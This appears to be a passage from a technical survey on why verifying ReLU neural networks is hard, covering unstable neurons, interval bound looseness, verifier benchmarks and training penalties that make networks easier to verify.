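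Verification is still hard when the network is shallow or narrow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide, if they can be deep. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius. Without nonlinear activations, verification reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out.

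All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size. Soltanalian adds random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, and proves that no complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every such network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. If they cannot, verification can be hard even without finely tuned weights, which training is unlikely to produce. But the networks to which the noise is added still encode logical formulas, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few unstable neurons, or with wide margins produced by training.

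### What an unstable neuron can cost

Li and colleagues give the worst-case complexity of complete methods as 2^(depth × width), where the exponent is roughly the total number of ReLUs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tightening bounds during branch-and-bound, gives an upper limit that depends only on the number of unstable neurons. U unstable neurons have at most 2^U combinations of signs, and each combination leaves a comparatively easy convex problem.

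If k of those neurons become stable, at most 2^(U−k) combinations remain, so the worst case shrinks by a factor of 2^k. Stabilising 10 neurons divides it by 1,024, and stabilising 20 divides it by about a million. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) concludes that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching.

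The bound can far exceed the work a verifier actually does. For example, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) are both unstable when z can take either sign, but they are never both active, and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z. More importantly, a verifier can often close a subproblem long before splitting every unstable neuron.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports results for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that was trained to make its robustness provable. On average, 121 of its neurons were unstable, which allows about 3 × 10^36 sign combinations, but the solver explored an average of only 1.9 nodes of its search tree. The same architecture had 546 unstable neurons after adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. Verification then took 136 seconds on average, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first network, and about 3% of the test images remained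 undecided at the 1,200-second limit.

The factor 2^k therefore does not predict how much time stabilising k neurons would save. A neuron that the verifier would never split counts towards U but may add little to the running time.

Networks with few inputs have a second upper limit, because a sign combination matters only if some input produces it. For a network with d inputs and up to n neurons in each of h hidden layers, the number of linear regions grows at most like n^(hd), and checking them one by one takes roughly that long. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can be essentially faster in general, assuming that the three-term logic problem above takes exponential time.

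With two inputs and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, n^(hd) is 256^8, or 2^64. That is huge, but much smaller than the 2^1,024 sign combinations of the 1,024 ReLUs. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as inputs, the formula gives 2^25,088, which is larger than 2^1,024, so it is no longer useful.

Typical networks have far fewer regions than these maxima. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. They found about half the square of the number of neurons at the start of training, and the count changed little afterwards. For 1,024 neurons, that would be about 524,000 regions. However, a plane has only two dimensions, and when a network has no more neurons than input dimensions, their bound on the average is again 2 to the number of neurons. The result therefore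 gives little reassurance about images.

### How width and depth affect the count

Widening a layer adds neurons that the verifier may have to split. Adding a layer does this too, but it can also make errors in the bounds grow further, which makes more neurons look unstable.

A network with two inputs and two neurons per layer shows the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ each vary between −0.2 and 0.2. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ − x₂ + 1, then applies ReLU. Each later layer takes the previous outputs a and b, computes a + b − 1 and a − b + 1, and applies ReLU. The two neurons in a layer have the same range:

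| Layer | Inputs to the two ReLUs | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ − x₂ + 1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| 2 | 2x₁ + 1 and 2x₂ + 1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.2, 1.8] |
| 3 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 and 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | [0.2, 1.8] | [−0.6, 2.6] |

Interval bounds are exact in the first layer because the inputs are independent. In the second layer, a + b − 1 could reach its upper bound of 1.8 only if both first-layer neurons output 1.4 at once, but one does so only at x₂ = 0.2 and the other only at x₂ = −0.2. These overly wide ranges widen again in the third layer, to [0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 1.8 + 1.8 − 1] = [−0.6, 2.6] for its first neuron. Both third-layer neurons count as unstable, although their inputs are always at least 0.2. A verifier relying on these bounds would allow for four sign combinations when only one occurs.

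The excess doubles every two layers. If the biases were large enough to keep every neuron active, continuing this pattern to 20 layers would make the intervals 1,024 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves the same kind of exponential growth for layers that only rotate their inputs, even when the true range does not grow.

Width also loosens interval bounds, but more slowly than depth does. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the size of the true output range divided by the size of the computed interval. For a two-layer linear network with random weights, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden width, so making the layer four times as wide halves it. At width 500, tightness is about 0.056. Tightness falls exponentially as the number of layers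 grows.

Training does not always fix this. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 around individual images for an adversarially trained four-layer image classifier, so the intervals were about a thousand times too wide. Training on the interval bounds raised tightness to 0.8, but accuracy fell from 81% to 63%. The conversion recipes do not include this kind of training.

Linear bound propagation finds the exact ranges in the three-layer example, because it loses precision only at unstable neurons and the first two layers have none. Depth still matters, because an error at one unstable neuron widens the ranges in later layers and can make more neurons there look unstable.

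### Counting the ReLUs

The architectures in the conversion studies differ enormously in their number of ReLUs. For the transformers, the table gives the number of ReLUs per token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). The parameter counts are approximate.

| Network | Calculation | ReLUs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer network, width 256 | 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 0.4 million |
| ResNet-18, 32×32 images | 5 × 65,536 + 4 × 32,768 + 4 × 16,384 + 4 × 8,192 | 557,056 | 11 million |
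| DeiT-Tiny | 12 × 768 | 9,216 per token | 6 million |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 per token | 124 million |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 per token | 6.7 billion |

The count in the first row is correct only if all four layers in the network used by Pérez-Corral and colleagues are hidden layers. If one is the output layer, the count is 768.

ResNet-18 applies ReLU after 17 layers. For 32×32 images, the first five of these each produce 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, which makes 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 ReLUs per layer. The network then halves the grid's height and width three times and doubles the number of channels each time, so the number of ReLUs per layer halves each time. The total is 557,056 ReLUs. *Flash* (2024), a paper on running networks on private data, gives 2,228,224 for 64×64 images, which is four times as many ReLUs for four times as many pixels.

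This count is for the version of ResNet-18 usually used on small images. The original design, made for larger photographs, shrinks the grid by a factor of four in each direction before the first block, so it would have only 47,104 ReLUs on a 32×32 image.

The ReLU count for each transformer is the number of blocks times the width of each block's feed-forward layer times the number of input tokens. DeiT-Tiny has 9,216 ReLUs per token. It normally divides a 224×224 image into 196 patches and adds one extra token, which gives 197 × 9,216 = 1,815,552 ReLUs. GPT-2 small has about 38 million over its full context of 1,024 tokens, and Llama-2-7B has about 35 million on a prompt of only 100 tokens. These counts leave out the other nonlinear steps in transformers, such as attention, which a verifier also has to handle.

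### From all neurons to unstable neurons

The table gives the maximum possible U for the ReLUs. The actual number of unstable neurons depends on the weights, the input region and the bounds. In the digit experiments of *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the share of unstable neurons ranged from 0.6% in a network with 48,064 ReLUs to 60% in one with 500. Verification took an average of 46 seconds per image for the larger network, which had 312 unstable neurons, and 312 seconds for the smaller one, which had 298. The verifier could rule out almost seven of the ten labels early for the larger network and none for the smaller one, so the number of unstable neurons does not explain the whole difference in time.

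Mao and colleagues put the usual share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and perturbation sizes common in the literature. For ResNet-18 on small images, that would be about 5,600 neurons. An 11% share, as in the adversarially trained digit classifier, would be about 63,000. Neither figure is an estimate for a converted ResNet-18, because the percentages come from different networks with different training.

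A smaller input region lowers U. In the three-layer example, the interval bounds for the last layer are 1 ± 8ε when each input varies by up to ε, while the true range is 1 ± 4ε. With ε = 0.2, both neurons look unstable under the interval bounds but are actually stable. With ε = 0.1, the interval is [0.2, 1.8], which shows that both are stable. Above ε = 0.25, both are truly unstable, and tighter bounds cannot make them stable.

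The effect is easiest to see in the first layer. A neuron there is unstable if |z| < εN, where z is its input at the centre of the region and N is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose z/N is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 across the layer. Then 31% of the neurons are unstable at ε = 8/255 and 8% at ε = 2/255. At ε = 0, the region is a single point and no neuron is unstable. Shrinking the region also weakens the property being proved, because the proof covers fewer inputs.

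The verifier has to use the smaller region when it computes its bounds. In another test on the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the verifier computed the bounds for all possible images and restricted them to the small box only afterwards. The query was the same, but the average time to solve the MILP rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of nodes from 1.9 to 650.

In language models, the number of unstable ReLUs also depends on which tokens the region changes. GPT-2 and Llama process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so a change to the first token can affect every position. If the region changes only the last token of a prompt, every neuron at the earlier positions keeps its value and is stable. GPT-2 small has at most 36,864 unstable ReLUs in that case, however long the prompt is.

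### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Parameter count, the usual measure of a network's size, is a poor guide to U. ResNet-18 has about 28 times as many parameters as the 4-layer network in the table but 544 times as many ReLUs. These ratios differ because a convolution reuses its weights across the whole image. In ResNet-18 for small images, the first layer has 1,728 weights and 65,536 ReLUs, while the last convolution has about 2.4 million weights and 8,192 ReLUs. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the number of ReLUs without adding any convolutional weights.

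Nearly a third of GPT-2 small's parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, which contains no ReLUs. The number of ReLUs also grows with every token in the prompt, while the parameter count stays the same. Two networks with the same architecture have equal parameter counts however they are trained, but the two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs had 121 and 546 unstable neurons.

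## Controlled experiments on unstable neurons and verification time

Comparing trained networks cannot show whether unstable neurons cause long verification times. The digit classifiers with 121 and 546 unstable neurons also had different weights, and probably different margins between the correct class and the others. Controlled experiments give better evidence. Some use networks built to be difficult for a known reason, and others change the number of unstable neurons without changing the network's function.

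### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) introduced VeriStress-GT, which generates verification queries with known answers, in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They ran five verifiers on 225 queries, all of them robust, so none had a counterexample. The table gives the number of queries each tool answered correctly, and a dash means the tool could not read the network. The limit was 600 seconds per query, or 360 seconds in the last three rows. The last two rows are existing competition benchmarks, which Troxell and colleagues reran.

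| Construction or benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contractive convolutional network | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mutually exclusive activations | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Radius just below the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
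| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Polynomial activations | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| MNIST fully connected | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 (convolutional) | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

The "constant on the box" networks have no unstable neurons. Their first layer computes t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) for each input x, where a and b are the bounds of x in the region. Both ReLUs output 0 throughout the region, so the result is always t, and every later neuron receives a constant and is stable. Troxell and colleagues added up to 50 layers after this step, and the four tools that could read the networks still took only 4 to 6 seconds on average.

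The networks with mutually exclusive activations contain pairs of unstable neurons that are never both inactive. One neuron in each pair has input γ + t and the other has γ − t, where γ is a positive constant and t depends on the network's input. These add up to 2γ, so they cannot both be negative. A pair's score is the larger of its two outputs, which is at least γ. The network's output for the correct class is the minimum of the pairs' scores, and its output for every other class is 0, so the correct class always wins by at least γ.

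Suppose γ = 0.1 and t ranges from −1 to 1. Both neurons then have inputs in [−0.9, 1.1], and interval bounds allow both to output 0 at once. With the right slopes, linear bound propagation can find the correct minimum of 0.1 for a single pair. But its bound can be loose when the network takes the lower of two pair scores r and s, computed as r − ReLU(r − s). The scores range from 0.1 to 1.1, so r − s can be anywhere in [−1, 1] if the pairs depend on different inputs. Replacing this ReLU with its upper line, (r − s + 1)/2, gives the bound (r + s − 1)/2, which can be as low as −0.4. The verifier then has to branch, although the true minimum is 0.1.

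These networks had between 2 and 128 pairs. PyRAT proved all 14 robust in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou timed out on most of them. Every tool received the same networks and regions, so the number of unstable neurons cannot explain the difference between tools.

The contractive networks show that a network can have many unstable neurons and still be verified. Troxell and colleagues chose biases to make a target share of neurons unstable, from 10% to 70%, yet all five tools proved all 50 networks robust. Each layer in these networks shrinks the differences between inputs, so the neurons' ranges are narrow and their relaxations probably add little error.

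Small networks can also be hard to verify when the query radius is close to the largest at which the network is robust. Troxell and colleagues computed this limit with MILP, then tested a slightly smaller radius. The networks had only two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each, but α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each failed on 12 of the 31 queries. On the robust networks, Marabou wrongly reported counterexamples for five of the 225 queries, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. A "not robust" answer therefore needs to be checked by running the network on the reported counterexample.

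### Five measures of difficulty

To explain the timeouts, Troxell and colleagues computed a "difficulty profile" for each query, consisting of five quantities that can be calculated without running a verifier. The table gives these quantities for the two-neuron network from the first section, y = 0.8 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1 and the property y > 0.2. The values assume many evenly spaced sample inputs.

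| Quantity | Definition | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Smallest margin found among sampled inputs | 0.1 |
| Interval gap | Minimum margin minus its interval bound, divided by the size of the minimum margin | 5 |
| Unstable fraction | Share of neurons whose interval bounds include both signs | 1 |
| Local regions | Logarithm of the number of different gradients among the samples, after rounding | 0.69 |
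| Effective gradient dimension | Average of (sum of absolute gradient entries)² divided by the sum of their squares | 0.25 |

The margin here is y − 0.2. Its minimum is 0.1 and its interval bound is −0.4, so the interval gap is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The gradient is either 0 or −1, so there are two local regions, and log 2 is 0.69.

The effective gradient dimension measures how many inputs the margin is sensitive to. It is 1 for a gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). In the two-neuron network, it is 1 on the quarter of the region where the gradient is −1 and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.25.

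Troxell and colleagues found that the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small. This is plausibly because a verifier can quickly isolate the relevant part of the region when only a few inputs affect the margin. Image classifiers are unlikely to benefit much from this. Seven consecutive oval21 queries had effective gradient dimensions above 1,000, and at most two of the five tools could prove each query.

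The input-corner networks suggest that loose bounds can also cause timeouts, even when the network's behaviour in the region looks simple. The wrong classes' scores in these networks are sums of up to 4,096 ReLUs with positive coefficients, so each score is highest at a corner of the input box. The sampled gradients showed only one local region and an effective gradient dimension near zero, but verification still slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew.

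These findings are associations, and queries with a small effective gradient dimension often come from particular constructions that also differ in other ways. The unstable fraction also depends on interval bounds, so a high value in a deep network may partly reflect loose bounds.

Troxell and colleagues considered the raw number of unstable neurons, but chose the fraction because it adjusts for network size. They also rejected parameter count because it "does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones". For ReLU-converted networks, both the number and the fraction are useful, because the same fraction means far more unstable neurons in ResNet-18 than in a small fully connected network.

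### The benchmark closest to a converted network

The MNIST fully connected benchmark is the closest in size to the small Fashion-MNIST classifier that Pérez-Corral and colleagues converted, which has 768 or 1,024 ReLUs. The benchmark's three digit classifiers have hidden layers of 256 neurons and between about 500 and 1,500 ReLUs each. When Troxell and colleagues reran the benchmark, the tools settled between 35 and 47 of the 90 queries within 360 seconds. The last 16 queries had interval gaps of at least 200,000, far larger than in the rest of the benchmark.

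This suggests that complete verification is feasible for many queries on networks of this size, but it does not predict the success rate for the converted classifier. That classifier learned a different task and was trained with a gradually sharpened GELU, so its margins and bounds could be better or worse.

The rerun may also understate what current tools can do, because Troxell and colleagues used a server without a graphics processor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that entrants could choose between machines of equal cost. The α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT teams chose one with a graphics processor, while the nnenum team chose one with more processor cores and no graphics processor.

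An earlier test suggests how large the difference could be. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran α,β-CROWN on the 2022 competition's version of the MNIST benchmark, on a GPU with a 900-second time limit. It settled 78 of the 90 queries, proving 56 properties and finding counterexamples to 22. In the rerun it settled 41. The longer time limit and differences in the tool's settings could explain part of this gap.

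### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) introduces ReluSplitter, a tool that replaces stable neurons with groups of neurons that compute the same output but include unstable ones. The tool provides the most direct test of whether unstable neurons slow verification.

Their example is a neuron ReLU(z) whose input z ranges from 3 to 7. It is stable and simply outputs z. ReluSplitter picks a number inside the range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

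p = ReLU(z − 4.5),  q = ReLU(4.5 − z),  output = ReLU(p − q + 4.5).

If z is above 4.5, then p = z − 4.5 and q = 0. If z is below 4.5, then p = 0 and q = 4.5 − z. In both cases p − q + 4.5 = z, so the output is unchanged. But the input to p ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input to q from −2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are unstable.

The replacement makes the relaxation looser. At z = 4.5, both p and q are 0, but their triangle relaxations allow either to be as large as 0.94. The verifier therefore has to allow values of p − q + 4.5 from 3.56 to 5.44, although the true value is 4.5. Branching on the sign of z − 4.5 removes the error. Like ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), p and q are never both active, so the new pair adds less complexity than two independent unstable neurons would.

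The larger network could take longer to verify simply because of its size. To control for this, Li and Nguyen made a second version with the same number of neurons and layers but no added instability. They split a stable neuron's input z into two positive shares, such as 0.3z and 0.7z. Each share passes through a ReLU, and the next layer adds the two outputs.

They started with queries that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and tripled the time limit for the modified versions. In the first ReLU layer, they replaced only the always-active neurons in fully connected networks, but all the filters in convolutional networks. The table gives verification time as a multiple of the time for the original network.

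| Benchmark and number of queries | Verifier | Same size, no added instability (mean) | Added instability (mean) | Added instability (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 156 | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | Marabou | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| | nnenum | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| MNIST fully connected, 41 | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| | Marabou | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
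| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| | nnenum | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Oval21, 86 | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| SRI ResNet, 67 | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

On the MNIST networks, adding stable neurons changed the mean verification time only slightly for most tools, while adding unstable neurons multiplied it by 6 to 13. The function and the property stayed the same, so this is good evidence that instability itself can slow verification.

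The effect varied greatly between queries. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST, the median query took only 1.1 times as long, but the worst took about 150 times as long. Many of the queries were so easy that start-up took most of the time, and Li and Nguyen found larger slowdowns on harder ones. Timeouts hide the full effect on the hardest queries. On the MNIST networks with added instability, Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 queries, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. Li and Nguyen reran 55 of the modified convolutional queries that had timed out, this time with a 20-minute limit, and only seven became solvable.

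The main exception is ACAS Xu, whose networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have only five inputs. Added instability had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN, probably because the tool splits the input region instead of the neurons when a network has few inputs. This fits the finding by Troxell and colleagues that unstable neurons matter less when the margin depends on few inputs.

The SRI ResNet results for α,β-CROWN are harder to interpret. The version with no added instability took 4.1 times as long on average, and the tool timed out on some of these queries despite quickly solving both the original and destabilised versions. Changing a network's structure can therefore affect a verifier's search independently of the number of unstable neurons.

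The VNN-COMP organisers have since adopted ReluSplitter queries as a benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that the benchmark was proposed because many older ones had become too easy or too hard to distinguish modern tools.

### Removing unstable neurons during the search

A verifier can also reduce the number of unstable neurons without changing the network. When it branches, a neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be stable in the part that one branch covers.

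Duong and colleagues added a step called stabilization to NeuralSAT. In a given branch, it selects up to 64 undecided neurons, starting with those with a bound close to zero, and uses an optimisation solver to compute tighter bounds for them. In one of their examples, the bounds on a neuron's input tighten from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9]. The neuron is then stable, so the search never has to branch on it.

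The step was tested on 51 hard robustness queries for digit classifiers with 700 to 5,100 neurons. Each query had a time limit of 900 seconds, and the averages count each timeout as 900 seconds.

| Version of NeuralSAT | Solved, of 51 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 867 |
| With stabilization | 6 | 833 |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| With parallel search and stabilization | 38 | 431 |
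| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| With parallel search, restarts and stabilization | 48 | 330 |

Stabilization helped with only two more queries on its own, but with 24 more once the tool could process many branches in parallel. Duong and colleagues explain that fixing neurons narrows the search tree, so a parallel search can cover more of it at each step. Stabilization took a noticeable share of the running time and fixed only a small percentage of neurons on average. It worked best early in the search, when fixing a neuron removes the most later branches.

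The finished version of NeuralSAT solved 48 of these queries and α,β-CROWN solved 40, but the choice of queries favoured NeuralSAT because Duong and colleagues had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds. The comparison between versions of NeuralSAT is more informative, but the extra solver calls also tighten the bounds of neurons that remain unstable, so the gain does not come only from having fewer unstable neurons.

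*Clip-and-Verify*, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the conditions that define a branch to tighten bounds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and a branch requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Another neuron has the input x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which has the range [−2.5, 1.5] over the original box. Since neither x₁ nor x₂ can exceed 1, the branch condition forces both to be at least 0. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box to these values, which narrows the neuron's input range to [−0.5, 1.5]. "Complete clipping" applies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 directly and gives [0.5, 1.5], so the neuron is stable.

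A general-purpose solver could find the same bounds, but too slowly to use in every branch. Zhou and colleagues report 0.0028 seconds per round for complete clipping on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, even when they stopped Gurobi after ten steps.

The table shows results on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region. "Relaxed" here includes a change in the order of operations that lets each new branch use its parent's conditions.

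| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Time (s) | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7.2 million | 281 | 138 |
| | Relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 | 139 |
| | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 | 139 |
| lsnc (neural controllers) | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 | 40 |
| | Relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 | 40 |
| | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 | 40 |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 | 194 |
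| | Relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 | 194 |
| | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 | 194 |

Reducing the number of subproblems did not always reduce the running time. On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time, because each one took longer to process.

The gains were smaller for image classifiers, where the verifier branches on neurons. Adding clipping to β-CROWN, the branching method in α,β-CROWN, raised the number of properties proved across four benchmarks (oval22, CIFAR-10 ResNet, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) from 334 to 351. Adding it to BICCOS, a stronger version that derives extra constraints, raised the number from 347 to 366.

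Clipping helped most on some very hard control problems. For one controller of a simulated quadrotor, the verifier had not finished after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it took about 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems. The results do not include how many neurons became stable, so they are clearer evidence of the value of tighter bounds than of fewer unstable neurons.

### What to measure after a conversion

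If a converted network has few or no unstable neurons in a region, the 2^U limit keeps the search small. If it has hundreds or thousands, the count alone is not enough to predict how long the verifier will run or whether it will finish.

One reason is that unstable neurons differ in how much error they introduce. For an input between l and u, the largest error in the triangle relaxation is −l·u/(u − l), at an input of zero. This is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] but only 0.01 for [−1, 0.01], although each range counts as one unstable neuron. The effect on the output also depends on the weights that follow. A converted network could therefore have many unstable neurons just below zero and still be fairly easy to verify, if few of them can rise far above zero within the region.

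Verifiers already account for such differences. Liao and colleagues use binary variables for only the few ReLUs that matter most to the result. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which ReLU to split next.

The number of unstable neurons is more useful for comparing two conversions of the same architecture, with the same test images, region size, bounding method and verifier. Even then, the conversion with fewer unstable neurons may also have different margins. This is a particular concern with penalties applied in training, because they change the weights as well as the count.

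A conversion study should therefore report the number of unstable neurons in each layer, the size of the region and the method used to compute the bounds. Counting with both interval bounds and a tighter method such as α-CROWN would show how many neurons only look unstable because the interval bounds are loose. The minimum margin, interval gap and effective gradient dimension would help explain any timeouts. For smooth activations, Troxell and colleagues count a neuron as unstable if its activation slope changes by more than a set threshold over its input range. A study could thus compute all these measures before and after conversion, although the smooth network's unstable fraction would depend on the threshold.

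None of these measures replaces running a complete verifier. The study should report how many properties were proved, refuted and left undecided by at least two tools, along with the time limit and hardware. Using more than one tool matters because the results for mutually exclusive activations ranged from 2 to 14 out of 14 depending on the tool. The study should also run the same queries on a network of the same architecture trained with ReLU from the start, to determine whether converted networks are easier or harder to verify than those trained with ReLU.

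## Training experiments that reduce the number of unstable neurons

A network's weights largely determine how many of its neurons are unstable around a given input, so several groups have changed the training process to favour stable neurons. They all worked with networks that used ReLU from the start, so none of their measurements come from a network converted from GELU or SiLU. Most trained from random weights, but two groups also modified already trained networks, which is closer to what a conversion does.

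### A penalty on the signs of the bounds

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues introduced the best-known stability penalty in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. A neuron is stable when its bounds l and u have the same sign, so the obvious quantity to maximise is sign(l)·sign(u). But this is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They used a smooth substitute instead and added it to the training loss for every neuron:

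−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is positive for a stable neuron and negative for an unstable one. With bounds of 1 and 2, the penalty is −tanh(3), or about −0.995. With bounds of −1 and 2, it is −tanh(−1), or about 0.76.

Training needs these bounds at every step for every image in the batch. Xiao and colleagues used interval bounds, which take only matrix multiplications and let gradients pass through to the weights. They also developed a tighter version. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and two neurons compute 2 + x and 2 − x. Both are always active, so their sum is always 4. Plain intervals give [2, 3] and [1, 2] for the neurons and [3, 5] for the sum. The tighter version treats active neurons as affine, so the x terms cancel, giving exactly 4.

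In the third layer of one digit classifier, an average of 32 neurons were unstable under the verifier's own bounds, 43 under the tighter intervals and 70 under plain intervals. The penalty acts even on neurons that only look unstable because the bounds are loose, which restricts the network for no benefit. With plain intervals, the penalised digit classifiers for ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3 had slightly more unstable neurons than the unpenalised ones (217 compared with 198, and 179 compared with 161), even though these networks had only three hidden layers.

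### How much sparse weights contributed

The penalty was the last of several steps that made the networks easier to verify. The table shows the effect of adding each step in turn for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1. The verifier was the MILP tool of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. For the first row, the limit was an hour and the test covered only 100 images.

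| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Average solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.2% | 19% | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + penalty on absolute weights | 99.0% | 82% | 505 | 22 |
| + removal of small weights | 99.0% | 89% | 503 | 12 |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.9% | 92% | 278 | 6.4 |
| + stability penalty | 98.7% | 94% | 101 | 0.5 |

The first two additions make the weights sparse. The penalty on absolute weights pushes many weights towards zero, and the next step sets those smaller than 0.001 to exactly zero. Together they raised the proved share from 19% to 89%, even though the training loss had no term for neuron stability.

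Smaller weights narrow the neurons' input ranges, and the number of unstable neurons fell by two thirds. Removing small weights is better evidence that sparsity itself speeds up verification, because it left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but nearly halved the solving time, probably by simplifying the solver's constraints.

The method in the fourth row replaces a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and with the identity if more than 90% do. The stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster and lowered test accuracy by about a quarter of a point. A larger penalty weight made verification 65 times faster than with no penalty, but lowered accuracy by one point.

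The next table gives the results before and after adding the stability penalty in the other settings.

| Data and radius | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Average solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 98.4% → 98.1% | 86% → 90% | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.8% → 97.3% | 78% → 81% | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.6% → 61.1% | 45.5% → 45.9% | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 |
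| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50.7% → 40.5% | 7% → 20% | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 |

Verification on MNIST was 4 to 13 times faster, with little loss of accuracy. The tradeoff was much worse on CIFAR-10. At the smaller radius, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and barely changed the share of test images proved robust. At the larger radius, that share nearly tripled, but accuracy fell by ten points. Attacks and proofs together put the share of robust images between 7% and 31% before the penalty and between 20% and 23% after it, so the verifier left far fewer images undecided, but the network may have become less robust.

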